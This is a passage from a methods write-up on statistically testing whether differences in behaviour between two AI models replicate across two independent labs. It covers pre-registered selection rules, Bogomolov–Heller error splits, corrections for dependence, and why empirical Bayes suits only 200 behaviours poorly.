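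The labs have to fix the selection rule for step 4 before lab A sees any results. For example, they could agree to select the 20 smallest p-values. Lab A can't choose the most interesting transcripts instead, and X's developer can't remove behaviours from the list after seeing the results. Lab A should send only the names of the behaviours, because lab B might change its prompts if it saw which prompts had worked.

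Twenty behaviours may be too many for lab B to test. Even if all 20 replicated, lab A's p-value limit would be 20 × 0.025 / 200, or 0.0025, so a behaviour with a larger p-value in lab A can never be listed as replicated. If only 14 of the 20 had p-values below 0.0025, lab B would waste time testing the other six, and including them would lower its own limit. For a list of 12 replicated behaviours, lab B's limit would be 0.015 if it tested 20 and 0.021 if it tested 14. The labs could avoid this by registering the Benjamini–Hochberg selection rule that Bogomolov and Heller recommend, here at a level of 0.025.

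The equal split of the 5% is a reasonable default. In one of Bogomolov and Heller's simulations, with two equally precise studies and fairly strong effects, the test found 79% of the replicated effects with an equal split and 81% with the best split, which gave 70% of the permitted error to the primary study. Only very uneven splits did much worse. Bogomolov and Heller suggest giving the primary study a larger share when it is expected to be the weaker of the two relative to its limit.

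A harder problem is that results for different behaviours depend on each other. Lab A tests the same two models throughout, and a fault in its scaffold could affect dozens of behaviours at once. To allow for any form of dependence within each lab, the analyst would have to divide lab A's limit by 5.88 and lab B's by 3.60. For a list of 12, that gives about 0.00026 and 0.0042. Lab A would then need about 470 runs per model in the earlier example instead of 360, which is a modest price for a guarantee that no longer depends on the behaviours being unrelated. (The two labs must still be independent of each other.)

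### Why 200 behaviours are few for empirical Bayes

An empirical Bayes analysis would need results for all 200 behaviours from both labs. In the example above, lab B would have to do 92,000 runs instead of 9,200. The analysis would then estimate the probability that each behaviour's effect hasn't replicated, but 200 behaviours provide little data for those estimates.

Like Heller and Yekutieli, the analyst would have to estimate a curve for the real effects in each lab. If only 20 of the 200 behaviours really differ between X and Y in lab A, the analyst has to estimate that curve from 20 z-scores without knowing which 20 they are. Chance can also push the estimated share of nulls to 1, as in the earlier example with 1,000 comparisons, and the method then drops the lab. Here that happens about 8% of the time, even if all 20 real differences fall outside the central band. With two such labs,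 the method will drop at least one about 15% of the time, leaving no replication to analyse.

In Heller and Yekutieli's simulations, the method exceeded its permitted error rate even with 1,000 independent hypotheses. The redesigned exercise has a fifth as many hypotheses, and they aren't independent. Bogomolov and Heller warn that the empirical Bayes approach may be unsuitable when there are few hypotheses and their dependence isn't limited to close neighbours, as is the case here.

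Adding models would increase the number of comparisons faster than the amount of information. Six models form 15 pairs, so 200 behaviours would give 3,000 comparisons. But for each behaviour, the five gaps between one model and the others determine the remaining ten, so only 1,000 of the comparisons would add information.
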